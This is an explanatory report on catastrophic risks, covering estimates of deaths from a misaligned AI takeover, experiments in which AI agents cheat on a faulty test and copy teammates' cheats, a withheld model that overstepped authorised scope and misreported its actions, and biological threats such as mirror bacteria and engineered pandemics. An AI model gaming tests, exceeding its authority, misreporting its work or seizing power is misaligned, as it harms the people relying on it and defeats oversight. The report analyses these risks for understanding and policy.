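The first is resources. Living things contain energy, and a system that could use that energy would have no reason to leave it alone. It might also take so much of the sun's energy that the Earth froze. Soares argues that it could mine asteroids and still use the Earth's resources, since it would use any resource that yielded more than it took to collect.

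The other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious competitor to the first. Killing people may be easier than watching them forever. Soares compares humanity's position to that of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses survive because some people like them.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to the post that an AI takeover could well involve billions of deaths, but that the chance is "more like a 50% than a 99%". He argued that an AI would gain little by killing people, and guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more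 than that on protecting wildlife and other things that most of them care about only slightly. An AI with even a very weak concern for human survival might therefore spare people.

Soares did not claim to have refuted this. In the post, he argues that complete indifference would be fatal, and separately that making an AI care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano disagrees with the second claim. He finds it hard to be confident that an AI would have no concern at all for the civilization that created it, because training tends to produce messy, mixed preferences.

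Christiano sees greater danger in conflict. If several AIs are fighting one another, a delay of a few days could decide who wins, so none may be able to spare the time to protect people. A relatively weak AI might also kill many humans because it could not otherwise stop them from interfering, while a very powerful one could make sure they posed no threat without killing them. A narrow victory by a weaker system may therefore kill more people than a victory by a stronger one.

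Ryan Greenblatt turns these considerations into numbers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. All of the estimates assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. The calculation begins with deaths from industrial expansion:

- An AI has some small motivation to keep humans alive with a probability of about 85 percent.
- There is about a 20 percent chance that such a motivation would not be enough, for example because the AI is impatient or is racing against others.
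- The chance that a small motivation exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or roughly 70 percent.

Greenblatt estimates about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. This allows for some AIs caring more strongly about people or not wanting to expand quickly. Fighting during the takeover adds to the danger. If expansion does not wipe people out, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of them on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. A few AIs might also have goals that involve killing people or changing them beyond recognition, which Greenblatt counts as death.

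Altogether, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. If humanity survives, about 35 percent of people die on average. The expected share of deaths is then

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51,

or about half of everyone alive. This average does not mean that half is the most likely death toll. It combines futures in which everyone dies with others in which almost nobody does.

The chance that most people die while some survive matters more for a technological dystopia. In a comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people. A later note lowered this to about 20 percent and gave a 40 percent chance that more than half would die, which implies about a 20 percent chance that the death toll falls between half and 99 percent. These revised figures are not quite consistent with the 25 percent chance of extinction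 in the longer essay, because extinction should be no more likely than the death of more than 99 percent of people. Greenblatt describes the numbers as rough.

A reader who replied to the essay put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent, instead of 85 percent. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, small motivations would then save people from industrial expansion only about one time in ten. This one assumption accounts for most of the difference between expecting half of humanity to die and expecting nearly all of it to die.

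Another reader, in a forum reply to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, doubts that an AI's slight concern for humans would help even if it existed. Someone who likes peaches much more than apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that could trade the Earth for a galaxy might take the galaxy every time, even if it were a tiny fraction of all galaxies. Greenblatt answers that this describes a slight preference, whereas the essay is about an AI willing to give up a little to keep humans alive, and that most people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy, even if they could make good use of it.

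Human behaviour supports Greenblatt's answer, but it is weak evidence about a mind that developers produced by a different process. The AI's concern might also be for something like a beautiful Earth or a thriving economy, which it could pursue by remaking the planet in a way that people could not survive.

More speculatively, Greenblatt suggests that an AI might spare humans in case it eventually meets aliens who care what happened to its makers and would reward it for sparing them. Soares grants that an AI might preserve human minds to sell to such aliens, but does not regard that as ordinary survival.

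### Would the rich be spared?

These arguments give a fully powerful AI no reason to prefer rich people. If it had some concern for individual humans, a farmer would count as much as a billionaire. If it cared only that the species continued, or kept people to satisfy some outside buyer, a small population would be enough, and health, age and genetic variety would be more useful than wealth in choosing whom to keep.

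Money is a claim on other people's goods and labour, and it works only while someone accepts it. An AI that already controlled the factories and could do the work itself would gain nothing by accepting payment. Soares's argument about rivals suggests that some rich or powerful people could be in more danger than others, because those who own data centres, run laboratories or command armies are most able to build a competitor or fight back.

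Officials and business owners might be exceptions. Greenblatt notes that an AI might avoid killing people in order to keep human allies during a transition, and these two groups could be valuable allies while people still followed their orders. But their usefulness would protect them only until the AI could manage without them.

Wealth offers more protection in the slow route. While property rights survive, people who own shares, land or energy supplies can live on the income from them after wages have collapsed, and they can outbid poorer people for food. They would probably be the last to suffer absolute disempowerment. But their protection would depend on courts and governments, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to become less responsive to humans in general.

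### What current systems have shown

No existing AI has attempted anything like the events described above. Experiments do show some of the smaller failures from which the argument starts.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how cheating spreads among AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected correct code. The only way to pass was a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

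In the first experiment, agents worked alone and 7 percent cheated. In the second, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' work. 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. After the record showed a cheat as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

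Rejecting cheats did not stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat, nearly always labeled as rejected, went on to cheat. On a new problem, the cheating rate was 70 percent for agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent for those that had first seen an empty record. This difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

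Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents limited the cheating rate to 12 percent after three rounds. Without them, it would have reached 30 percent. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

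The results bear on two steps of the chain by showing how a failure can spread between systems and why tests on isolated agents may miss it. They also show that the spread is not inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In a team experiment, two warnings reduced cheats from 61 in 80 to 2 in 80.

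The behavior in these experiments falls far short of a takeover. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Many agents seem to have treated the word "accepted" as permission, and some said so in their reasoning. This suggests confusion about which rule applied at least as much as it suggests defiance. None of the experiments gave an agent the chance to gain lasting power or harm anyone, so they cannot show whether an agent would do either.

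OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the worry about deception. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it was withholding the model because it fell short on safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had been due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex the next month. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within the scope that users had authorised and one of reporting what it had done. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, also reports the decision, citing The New York Times.

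A system that exceeds its authority and misreports its actions is harder to supervise, and the newer model was worse than its predecessor on both counts. Greater ability evidently does not improve behaviour by itself. But the comparison is little evidence of how often the model misbehaved or how serious the effects were, and false reports about a task are not evidence of a wish to harm people. Testing also worked as a safeguard in this case. It found a problem and the company withheld the model, which is one way the chain can break at its first step. It is not known whether tests would still find the problem in a system much more capable than its testers.

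### The case against a deadly takeover

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, is among the best-known sceptics. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that people wrongly connect intelligence with a drive to dominate. Plenty of intelligent people show no interest in ruling others. Humans have the drive because they evolved as social animals that compete for status and mates, and engineers need not build it into a machine. LeCun has also argued that developers can build obedience and safety limits into a system's objectives and correct mistakes as they find them, much as engineers made aircraft safer.

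LeCun's argument is a good reply to stories about machines that hate or envy people, but it does not answer the instrumental argument, which requires no inborn drive. In the disease example, the system favours staying on because that makes a cure more likely. His stronger claim is therefore that developers can choose safe objectives and repair bad ones. Nobody has shown whether this will work for a superintelligence. Aircraft designers could learn from crashes because each one left the rest of the world intact. Trial and error would be enough for AI only if the early failures were similarly limited.

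Other sceptics emphasise that thinking does not by itself produce factories, energy or soldiers. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that superhuman performance alone does not establish an existential danger, because a system also needs resources, authority and cooperation, which people can refuse to provide. One critic commenting on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* lists obstacles that include capital, robotic skill, cooling, regulation and competition from other AIs. The critic argues that getting past all of them in hours or days would be nearly impossible, no matter how intelligent the system was.

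This objection is serious against an overnight takeover by a single program, but weaker against one that takes years. Another participant in the discussion agreed that hours or days were unrealistic. He or she expected about three years to pass between AI doing 20 percent of research and development and AI doing all of it, with superintelligence following within about six more months. On that timetable, a system would not have to seize most of what it needed, because companies and governments would have been handing it over for profit or security. The system's lack of a body would not protect people either if others were willing to build robots or carry out its instructions.

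A longer transition does give people more chances. The first AI to attempt a takeover might be too weak to succeed, and its failure could persuade governments to act. There may also be many systems with different goals, and each could gain more by trading with people and obeying laws than by starting a war. But a failed attempt could still kill a great many people. Rival AIs could also make a bargain that left humans out, much as colonial powers took control of other people's land even though they fought one another for centuries.

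The sceptics' strongest argument is that the complete story requires many things to go wrong, several of which nobody has observed. Their case would be stronger if people were keeping AI systems away from money, infrastructure and weapons. People could choose to do this, but competition discourages it.

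## How an irreversible biological change could kill most people

Few biological changes could kill most people, and some irreversible ones would kill hardly anyone. A microbe capable of it would need only hosts and a way to reach them, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would first have to gain power.

### What makes a change irreversible

Living things reproduce, so a handful can become billions, whereas a chemical spill weakens as it spreads because no more of the chemical appears. Offspring inherit the biological change, and natural selection favours any that resist a drug or escape a safeguard. Nobody can recall the organism, and if it also settles in wild animals, soil or water, curing every human patient will not get rid of it.

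Health workers wiped out smallpox in the 1970s because the vaccine worked, the disease made people visibly ill and the virus lived only in humans. Plague, which caused the Black Death, also infects wild rodents and survives on several continents more than six centuries later.

The table compares four changes. Heritable edits are changes to the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo that pass to later generations.

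| Change | How it spreads | Could people undo it? | Could it kill most people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | From person to person | Possibly, unless it settles in animals | Only with a very rare combination of traits |
| Mirror bacteria | Through hosts, soil and water, if they can grow there | Almost certainly not, once established | Plausibly, though nobody can test it directly |
| Gene drive with unforeseen effects | From parents to offspring within a species | Perhaps in part | Very unlikely |
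| Harmful heritable edits in humans | From parents to children | Doctors could stop, but carriers would remain | No, unless nearly every family used them for decades |

### The arithmetic of a pandemic

An engineered pandemic is a worldwide outbreak of a germ that people have made more dangerous. Its death toll depends on how many people catch the disease and what share of them die.

Let R0 be the number of people each case infects at the start, when nobody is immune, and let z be the share of the population that has caught the disease by the end. If infections fall at random, the average person has R0 × z chances of catching it over the whole epidemic, and escapes them all with probability exp(−R0 z). The share that escapes is also 1 − z, so

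z = 1 − exp(−R0 z).

With R0 = 3, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, is about 94 percent. The other 6 percent escape infection because too few susceptible people remain to keep the disease spreading. To kill more than half of the population, the disease would have to kill more than about 53 percent of those who catch it (0.5 / 0.94).

| People each case infects at the start | Share who catch the disease | Fatality rate needed to kill half of everyone |
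|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 86% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 53% |
| 6 | 99.7% | just over 50% |

If R0 is below about 1.4, no fatality rate is high enough, because fewer than half of all people fall ill.

The table also shows that distancing makes it harder for a disease to kill most people. If people halve their contacts early on, a disease with an R0 of 3 spreads like one with an R0 of 1.5, and it would have to kill 86 percent of those it infects to kill half the population. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people cut their contacts sharply to avoid a disease that killed about 1 percent or less of those infected. They would probably do more to avoid one that killed half. But distancing has to last until the disease is gone or a vaccine arrives. If people return to normal while the germ is still circulating, the share of people infected climbs back towards 94 percent.

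Isolation further raises the fatality rate required to kill most people. If a fifth of humanity is never exposed and the disease spreads as before among the rest, that rate rises from 53 to 66 percent. If the rest also halve their contacts, only 47 percent of humanity catches the disease, so most people survive even if every patient dies.

A less lethal disease could also kill most people if it led to deaths from other causes. A disease with an R0 of 3 that killed 30 percent of its victims, roughly as smallpox did, would directly kill 28 percent of humanity. The death toll would exceed half of humanity if a third of the survivors then died of hunger, violence or untreated illness. The formula also depends on survivors staying immune and on the germ having no reservoir in animals or the environment.

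The Black Death came close to these figures in Europe, where it killed an estimated 30 to 60 percent of the population. Europeans did not know what caused it and had no effective treatment. It killed a far smaller share of the world's people, partly because it never reached the Americas or Australia. Air travel has since removed much of the protection that isolation provided, although modern medicine can now prevent or treat many diseases.

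Few known diseases both spread easily and kill most of the people they infect. Measles spreads very easily but kills a small share of patients, while rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms but hardly ever passes between people. An engineer might combine these traits, but nobody has publicly shown that this is possible. John Sotos, a physician and retired air force colonel, warns in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* against treating Covid-19 as the worst case. Untreated HIV, for example, can spread for years before its carriers fall ill, and distancing works poorly when nobody knows whom to avoid. Sotos also argues that defenders start at a disadvantage because a microbe can spread faster than people can develop and distribute a remedy.

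In July 2026 the White House approved a ban on federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the US agency that prepares for health emergencies. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the dangerous kind can make a germ deadlier or more contagious. Because the policy works through funding, it has less influence over laboratories that take no federal money.

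### Why mirror bacteria might spread unchecked

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. On its own it would work just as an ordinary bacterium does, but its molecules would fit poorly with those of other living things.

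Mirror bacteria do not exist. *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues, makes the main case against creating them. Some of these researchers had hoped for years to make mirror bacteria, and most at first doubted that the danger was serious.

The argument begins with the immune system. The body detects bacteria when its receptors bind to molecules of a particular shape, which triggers many later defences. Immune cells also cut up bacterial proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably provoke antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore go largely undetected and survive much of the immune response.

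Mirror bacteria could enter the body without any special mechanism, through the small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs that ordinary bacteria constantly slip through. The immune system usually clears ordinary bacteria, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying until their numbers alone did fatal damage. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria could also infect an unusually wide range of species, because they would not depend on traits specific to one host.

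Outside the body, bacteria die mainly because viruses infect them and larger microbes eat them. A natural virus could not reproduce in a mirror cell, because the cell could not read the virus's genes, and a microbe that swallowed a mirror cell might be unable to digest it. In a stable population, bacteria divide as fast as they die, so a mirror strain that divided half as fast as its natural counterpart would still multiply if it died less than half as fast.

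Plants and animals recognise bacteria in similar ways, so crops, livestock and wild species could also be vulnerable, and people who never caught the infection might still go hungry. A longer technical report by many of the same researchers, quoted by Hanks in the online magazine The Debrief, warns that mirror bacteria could drive some species extinct. Losing a species that many others depend on could then disrupt a whole ecosystem.

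The limit in the pandemic formula also does not apply to a germ that lives in soil and water, because the germ can survive after it runs out of new people to infect. If everyone faced a 5 percent risk of a fatal infection every year, half of the people alive at the start would be dead after about 14 years. At 2 percent a year, it would take about 34 years. These rates are invented, but they show how a modest yearly risk could eventually kill more people than a severe epidemic. However, a slow catastrophe would give people more time to find defences.

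### Containing or treating an infection

Researchers could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. This would reduce the danger from an accident, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without the nutrient, or someone might make a version that doesn't need it. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, cite a count of roughly 70 incidents between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidents, in which human actions exposed people to high-risk germs. Laboratories can usually contain such an incident, but one escape of mirror bacteria might be permanent.

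A few existing antibiotics should still work against mirror bacteria, because they have no handedness or contain both forms, and researchers could make mirror versions of others. But antibiotics normally help an immune system that is already fighting the infection. Cooper and Sweere draw a rough comparison with two kinds of inherited disorder that disable part of the immune system. At least 40 percent of patients with these disorders die despite intensive treatment, and mirror bacteria might evade more defences than either disorder removes.

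Even good medicine could not protect every forest and field. Researchers might release mirror viruses to attack the bacteria, but according to the technical report these "would have little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms". Cooper and Sweere explain that as the bacteria became scarce, the viruses would run out of hosts and die back before killing them all, except perhaps in small or isolated areas.

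### How strong is the case?

All this evidence is indirect because no mirror organism exists to study. Researchers have instead tested mirror molecules and reasoned from immune disorders and invasive species. *Microbial Primer* also comes from people already involved in the campaign to prevent mirror life. Cooper signed the 2024 paper, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which calls for more preventive action.

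One dispute is whether mirror organisms could find enough food in the wild. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a study in which hunger is a high barrier, because the organisms would need large amounts of mirror sugars and amino acids. Cooper and Sweere agree that these are rare and that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly. But glycerol and several other common nutrients have no handedness, and soil, fresh water and living tissue contain enough of them for some growth. A mirror microbe that lived on sunlight would avoid most of the problem, so experts at a British roundtable in January 2025 considered it arguably the greatest threat, according to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025).

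The roundtable also noted that a mirror bacterium's reversed shape might make it less harmful, for example by stopping it from invading cells. Nobody knows whether this would outweigh its ability to hide from the immune system. Adamala and colleagues think uncontrolled growth could kill even if the bacterium didn't invade cells.

The immune system might also respond to mirror bacteria better than feared. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) gives the example of the anthrax bacterium, whose outer coat contains a mirror-form amino acid. Animals given a vaccine made from that material produced antibodies, so the body can recognise at least some mirror molecules. *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025) adds that the complex sugars on bacteria have a less uniform handedness than proteins or DNA. A whole mirror bacterium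 might therefore provoke a stronger response than mirror proteins alone.

The protection these remaining defences would give depends on how they are connected. If they work independently, the ones that still function could partly make up for those that fail. If each defence needs a signal from the one before, a single failure could disable the whole chain. Cooper and Sweere consider it hard to model which pattern would dominate, and the difference could determine whether an infection is treatable or usually fatal.

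Zhu mainly objects that mirror organisms are very far off. Zhu's laboratory took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest single mirror chain reported by September 2025. The laboratory has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles a cell's proteins. A living mirror cell would need hundreds or thousands of different components in the right arrangement, and nobody has yet built even an ordinary cell from separate parts.

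Other estimates are shorter. The 2024 paper put the capability at least a decade away, and Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate ten to thirty years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports a similar range and a cost of about half a billion dollars, which many governments and some individuals could afford.

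A long delay would give people time to prepare, but it would not make the organism less deadly. The disputes over food and immunity matter more for the death toll, and researchers can study both without making mirror life. For instance, they can test how ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients, which is the reverse of mirror bacteria growing on ordinary nutrients.

### Where to stop the research

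Scientists disagree more about which research to restrict than about whether to release a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues want to ban both work aimed at making mirror bacteria and the production of a full set of mirror genes or proteins. They would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, because these could lead to longer-lasting medicines. Zhu supports preventing dangerous organisms but thinks it is too early to limit basic research. Zhu would reconsider when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural components, and expects a mirror version to take much longer after that.

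A pause at that point would work only if governments could agree on rules before anyone used the same method to make a mirror cell. Some scientists want to stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). That would end a project Zhu's group has worked on for years. Other researchers still see benefits in making a mirror cell. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes meetings in Japan where speakers discussed the risks of mirror life alongside possible uses such as new drugs and mirror silk.

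Official bodies have mostly urged caution. WHO, the UN's health agency, said in February 2026 that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. The following month the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. The board has concluded that mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity". RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) calls prevention "the only reliable defense", because the knowledge to copy and alter a mirror organism could spread quickly once one existed.

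None of these documents binds laboratories. No research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), although the European Union, the United States and China have funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. A secret release would be difficult to detect. The Government Office for Science notes that current biological monitoring recognises only molecules of ordinary handedness, and *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes an optical test to help fill this gap.

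### Gene drives and edited embryos

A gene drive can also spread without further human help, but it would be a very poor way to kill most people. A parent with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half of its offspring. A perfect drive reaches all of them and copies itself, so that they carry it twice. If q is the drive's share of all copies of the gene, and animals mate at random, its share in the next generation is

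1 − (1 − q)².

A gene drive that starts at 1 percent reaches about 28 percent after five generations and 99 percent after nine, if it does not harm its carriers. Many mosquitoes could go through nine generations in less than a year. Humans would need more than two centuries, enough time for people to notice the spread.

An unforeseen effect on another species is more likely. A gene drive meant to wipe out one malaria mosquito might spread to a related species through interbreeding, or deprive other animals of food. The damage could be permanent, since a second drive might replace the first without restoring what it had destroyed. But the damage would starve most people only if it ruined several staple crops at once. Wheat, rice and maize supply close to half of the world's calories, and none of them needs insects for pollination.

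Heritable edits in humans spread even more slowly, because an edited gene normally passes to only half of a carrier's children. In 2018 it emerged that a Chinese researcher had helped create twin girls with altered genes meant to protect them from HIV. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) has urged member states to ban pregnancies with edited embryos, according to PACE's *Heritable genome editing in human beings*. In *Call for a 10-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing* (2025), three scientific and industry bodies asked for an international pause.

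Both have good reasons, including the risk of side effects in children who could not consent, but mass death is not a realistic risk. About 130 million children are born each year, so even if doctors edited every one of them, reaching 4 billion people would take about thirty years. A hidden flaw that killed only in middle age might go unnoticed for that long, but it could kill most people only if nearly every family had accepted the same edit. An edit that caused infertility would reduce births without killing anyone, and it would tend to die out because its carriers would have fewer children.

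### Does AI make an attack easier?

If AI lets beginners do what only specialists can do now, many more people could try to engineer a pandemic. The evidence so far differs between computer work and laboratory work.

In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. Some could use leading AI models, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. A combined estimate suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small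 hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found a much larger effect on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

Together, the two studies suggest that AI had supplied much of the knowledge people lacked before it did much to improve their practical skill. Neither study involved creating a dangerous germ, and a person who completes a few exercises is still very far from causing a pandemic. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it may understate how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help.

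For mirror life, the larger concern is that AI will speed up expert research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that current models predict mirror components poorly because they have little data to learn from, though AI may still accelerate the field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, ten to thirty years of work on mirror life would take one to three years. But the paper also argues that gains would be slower in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Mirror biology seems to be such a field, since Zhu spent years working on a single protein.

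### Would biotechnology bring disaster first?

Sotos concludes that worries about superintelligence are "at most secondary", because many humans can already misuse biotechnology. The argument rests on a formula. If N people can each end civilization, and each does so with probability P in any given year, the median time until someone succeeds is

T = ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P)).

When P is small, T is close to 0.69 / (N × P). With 3,000 capable people, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, T is 231 years. With 30,000 people, it is 23 years. A superintelligence no more dangerous than one of the 3,000 would shorten the 231 years by only 28 days.

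The arithmetic is correct if people act independently, but nobody knows N or P. In one calculation, Sotos sets P at one in a million and N at 180,000, the approximate number of people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. That gives civilization a median lifespan of 3.8 years. Under these assumptions, it had about a 14 percent chance of surviving the eleven years since 2015, so its survival does not disprove them. But Sotos suspects that one in a million is too low, and if P were one in 100,000, the chance of surviving would have been about one in 400 million.

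The most likely explanation is that very few of the 180,000 could end civilization. Someone can publish papers without being able to make and release a germ with the necessary traits, which the pandemic arithmetic shows would have to be extreme. Sotos also defines collapse as a profound loss of technological capacity, which could happen without most people dying.

The effect of superintelligence also depends on how many people are already capable of ending civilization. Sotos treats a superintelligence with a 5 percent chance of ending civilization each year as equal to 50,000 such people. If 180,000 people were already capable, its arrival would shorten the median time until civilization ends from 3.8 years to 3.0. If there were 3,000, the median would fall from 231 years to 13. Superintelligence therefore makes little difference in this model only if humans are already close to destroying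 civilization without it. The model leaves out the chance that a superintelligence would help thousands of people build weapons, or help others defend against them.

The practical advice still holds despite these objections. A misaligned system would need physical means to kill people, and in the AI 2027 scenario it uses biological weapons. Sotos points out that even a brilliant plan can require materials that take time to produce, such as billions of doses of a virus. That delay could give controls on dangerous biology time to stop a human attacker or an AI.

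## How wealth and privileged access could protect a few

Time to prepare helps only people who know about the danger and can protect themselves. Money buys some kinds of protection, others come with a public office or a job, and a few of the most valuable cannot be bought.

Several modest advantages can add up to a large one. In a pandemic, a person's chance of dying is

P(death) = P(exposure) × P(infection, if exposed) × P(death, if infected).

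Suppose, as an invented example, that these three chances are 90, 90 and 70 percent for most people, so 57 percent of them die. A remote house lowers the first chance, a good respirator the second and an effective drug the third, while a vaccine may lower both the second and the third. Someone who halves all three has a 7 percent chance of dying, an eighth of most people's. The advantages multiply this way only if they don't all depend on the same thing, such as deliveries from outside.

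| Protection | Rough cost | Who has it now | What gives access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Almost nothing to pass on | Officials, laboratory staff and the companies they brief | Office or employment |
| A remote place to go | From the price of a cabin to hundreds of millions of dollars | Owners of distant property, and people who already live far away | Money, citizenship or birth |
| A stocked shelter | $1.5 million to more than $8 million for a luxury unit | Rich buyers, some officials and nearly everyone in Switzerland | Money, office or public policy |
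| Vaccines and drugs | About $20 for a dose of vaccine and $530 for a course of antiviral pills | Whoever ordered first or has the factory | Nationality, office or employment |
| Clean air and protective equipment | About $1 for a disposable respirator and $100 or more for a room filter | Hospitals, some workplaces and people who bought early | Money or employment |
| Stronger AI for defence | Billions of dollars to develop | AI companies, governments and selected testers | Employment, office or selection |
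| Influence over rationing | No open price | Senior officials and their advisers | Office or connections |

The shelter prices are from 2017. Those for vaccines and pills are what the US government paid for early orders of Pfizer's Covid-19 products.

### Warning and a place to go

People who receive an early warning can share it with everyone or only with a small circle. After a laboratory accident, the staff would probably know first, followed by officials and any companies the officials chose to brief. Outbreaks grow fast enough for a short head start to matter. If cases double every three days, as they did in many places early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a family that leaves a city two weeks before its neighbours travels when only about one twenty-fifth as many people are infected.

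The family also needs somewhere to go. Wealth and influence helped the investor Peter Thiel obtain New Zealand citizenship in 2011, although he had told the government that he had no immediate plan to live there. According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, he promised to promote the country abroad, which the government considered very valuable. Thiel then planned a complex of about 18 acres on a remote part of the South Island, with accommodation for himself and guests built into the hills. The planning authority refused permission because of the damage it would do to the landscape.

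Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told The New Yorker in October 2016 that if a pandemic came, his backup plan was to fly with Peter Thiel to New Zealand. He also said he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and other supplies, and land on the Californian coast that he could fly to (quoted in SFist, 2016). He named a synthetic virus and an attack by AI among the dangers people feared most. His own account is better evidence than rumour, but it describes what he owned and planned ten years ago.

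Thiel's more recent interest in Argentina is harder to interpret. The writer Futrelle suggests that very rich people may be looking for refuges in South America in case of disaster. New Lines Magazine considers this less plausible than the economist Francesca Bria's explanation, which does not depend on fear. Owning property in a distant country does not show that someone plans to hide there.

### Private shelters, documented and rumoured

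The best-documented private shelter belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's Top-Secret Hawaii Compound* (Scrimgeour, 2023), a Wired investigation based on planning documents and unnamed sources, describes a self-sufficient 1,400-acre estate on the island of Kauai. The estate already produced food, and the plans included a water tank 55 feet across and 18 feet high, which would hold about 1.2 million litres. The underground shelter covers about 5,000 square feet, more than twice the area of an average American family home (Fortune, 2024), and reportedly has its own energy source. Fortune (2026) describes the ranch as a $300 million property and reports that Zuckerberg bought about 1,000 more acres in 2025.

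Asked in 2024 whether the shelter was a doomsday bunker, Zuckerberg said that it was "just like a little shelter" and compared it to a basement. Some workers guessed that they were building "a vast underground city", but Fortune reports this only as speculation by anonymous people. It also repeats a rumour that Bill Gates has underground areas beneath all his homes, but offers no evidence comparable to the Hawaiian planning documents.

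People with far less money than Zuckerberg can buy space in commercial shelters, though few can afford it. In 2017 The New Republic reported that half a floor in the Survival Condo Project, a converted American missile silo, was priced at $1.5 million and a two-level penthouse at $4.5 million. The cheaper unit cost about 25 times what a typical American household earned in a year. The developer had sold every unit and said the building could support 75 people for five years. Another company, Rising S, charged more than $3 million for the cheapest of its luxury bunkers and more than $8 million for one with a bowling alley and a swimming pool. The Financial Times had reported that the sellers of a former military bunker in Switzerland would not reveal its location until a buyer proved they could spend £25 million. These are old asking prices.

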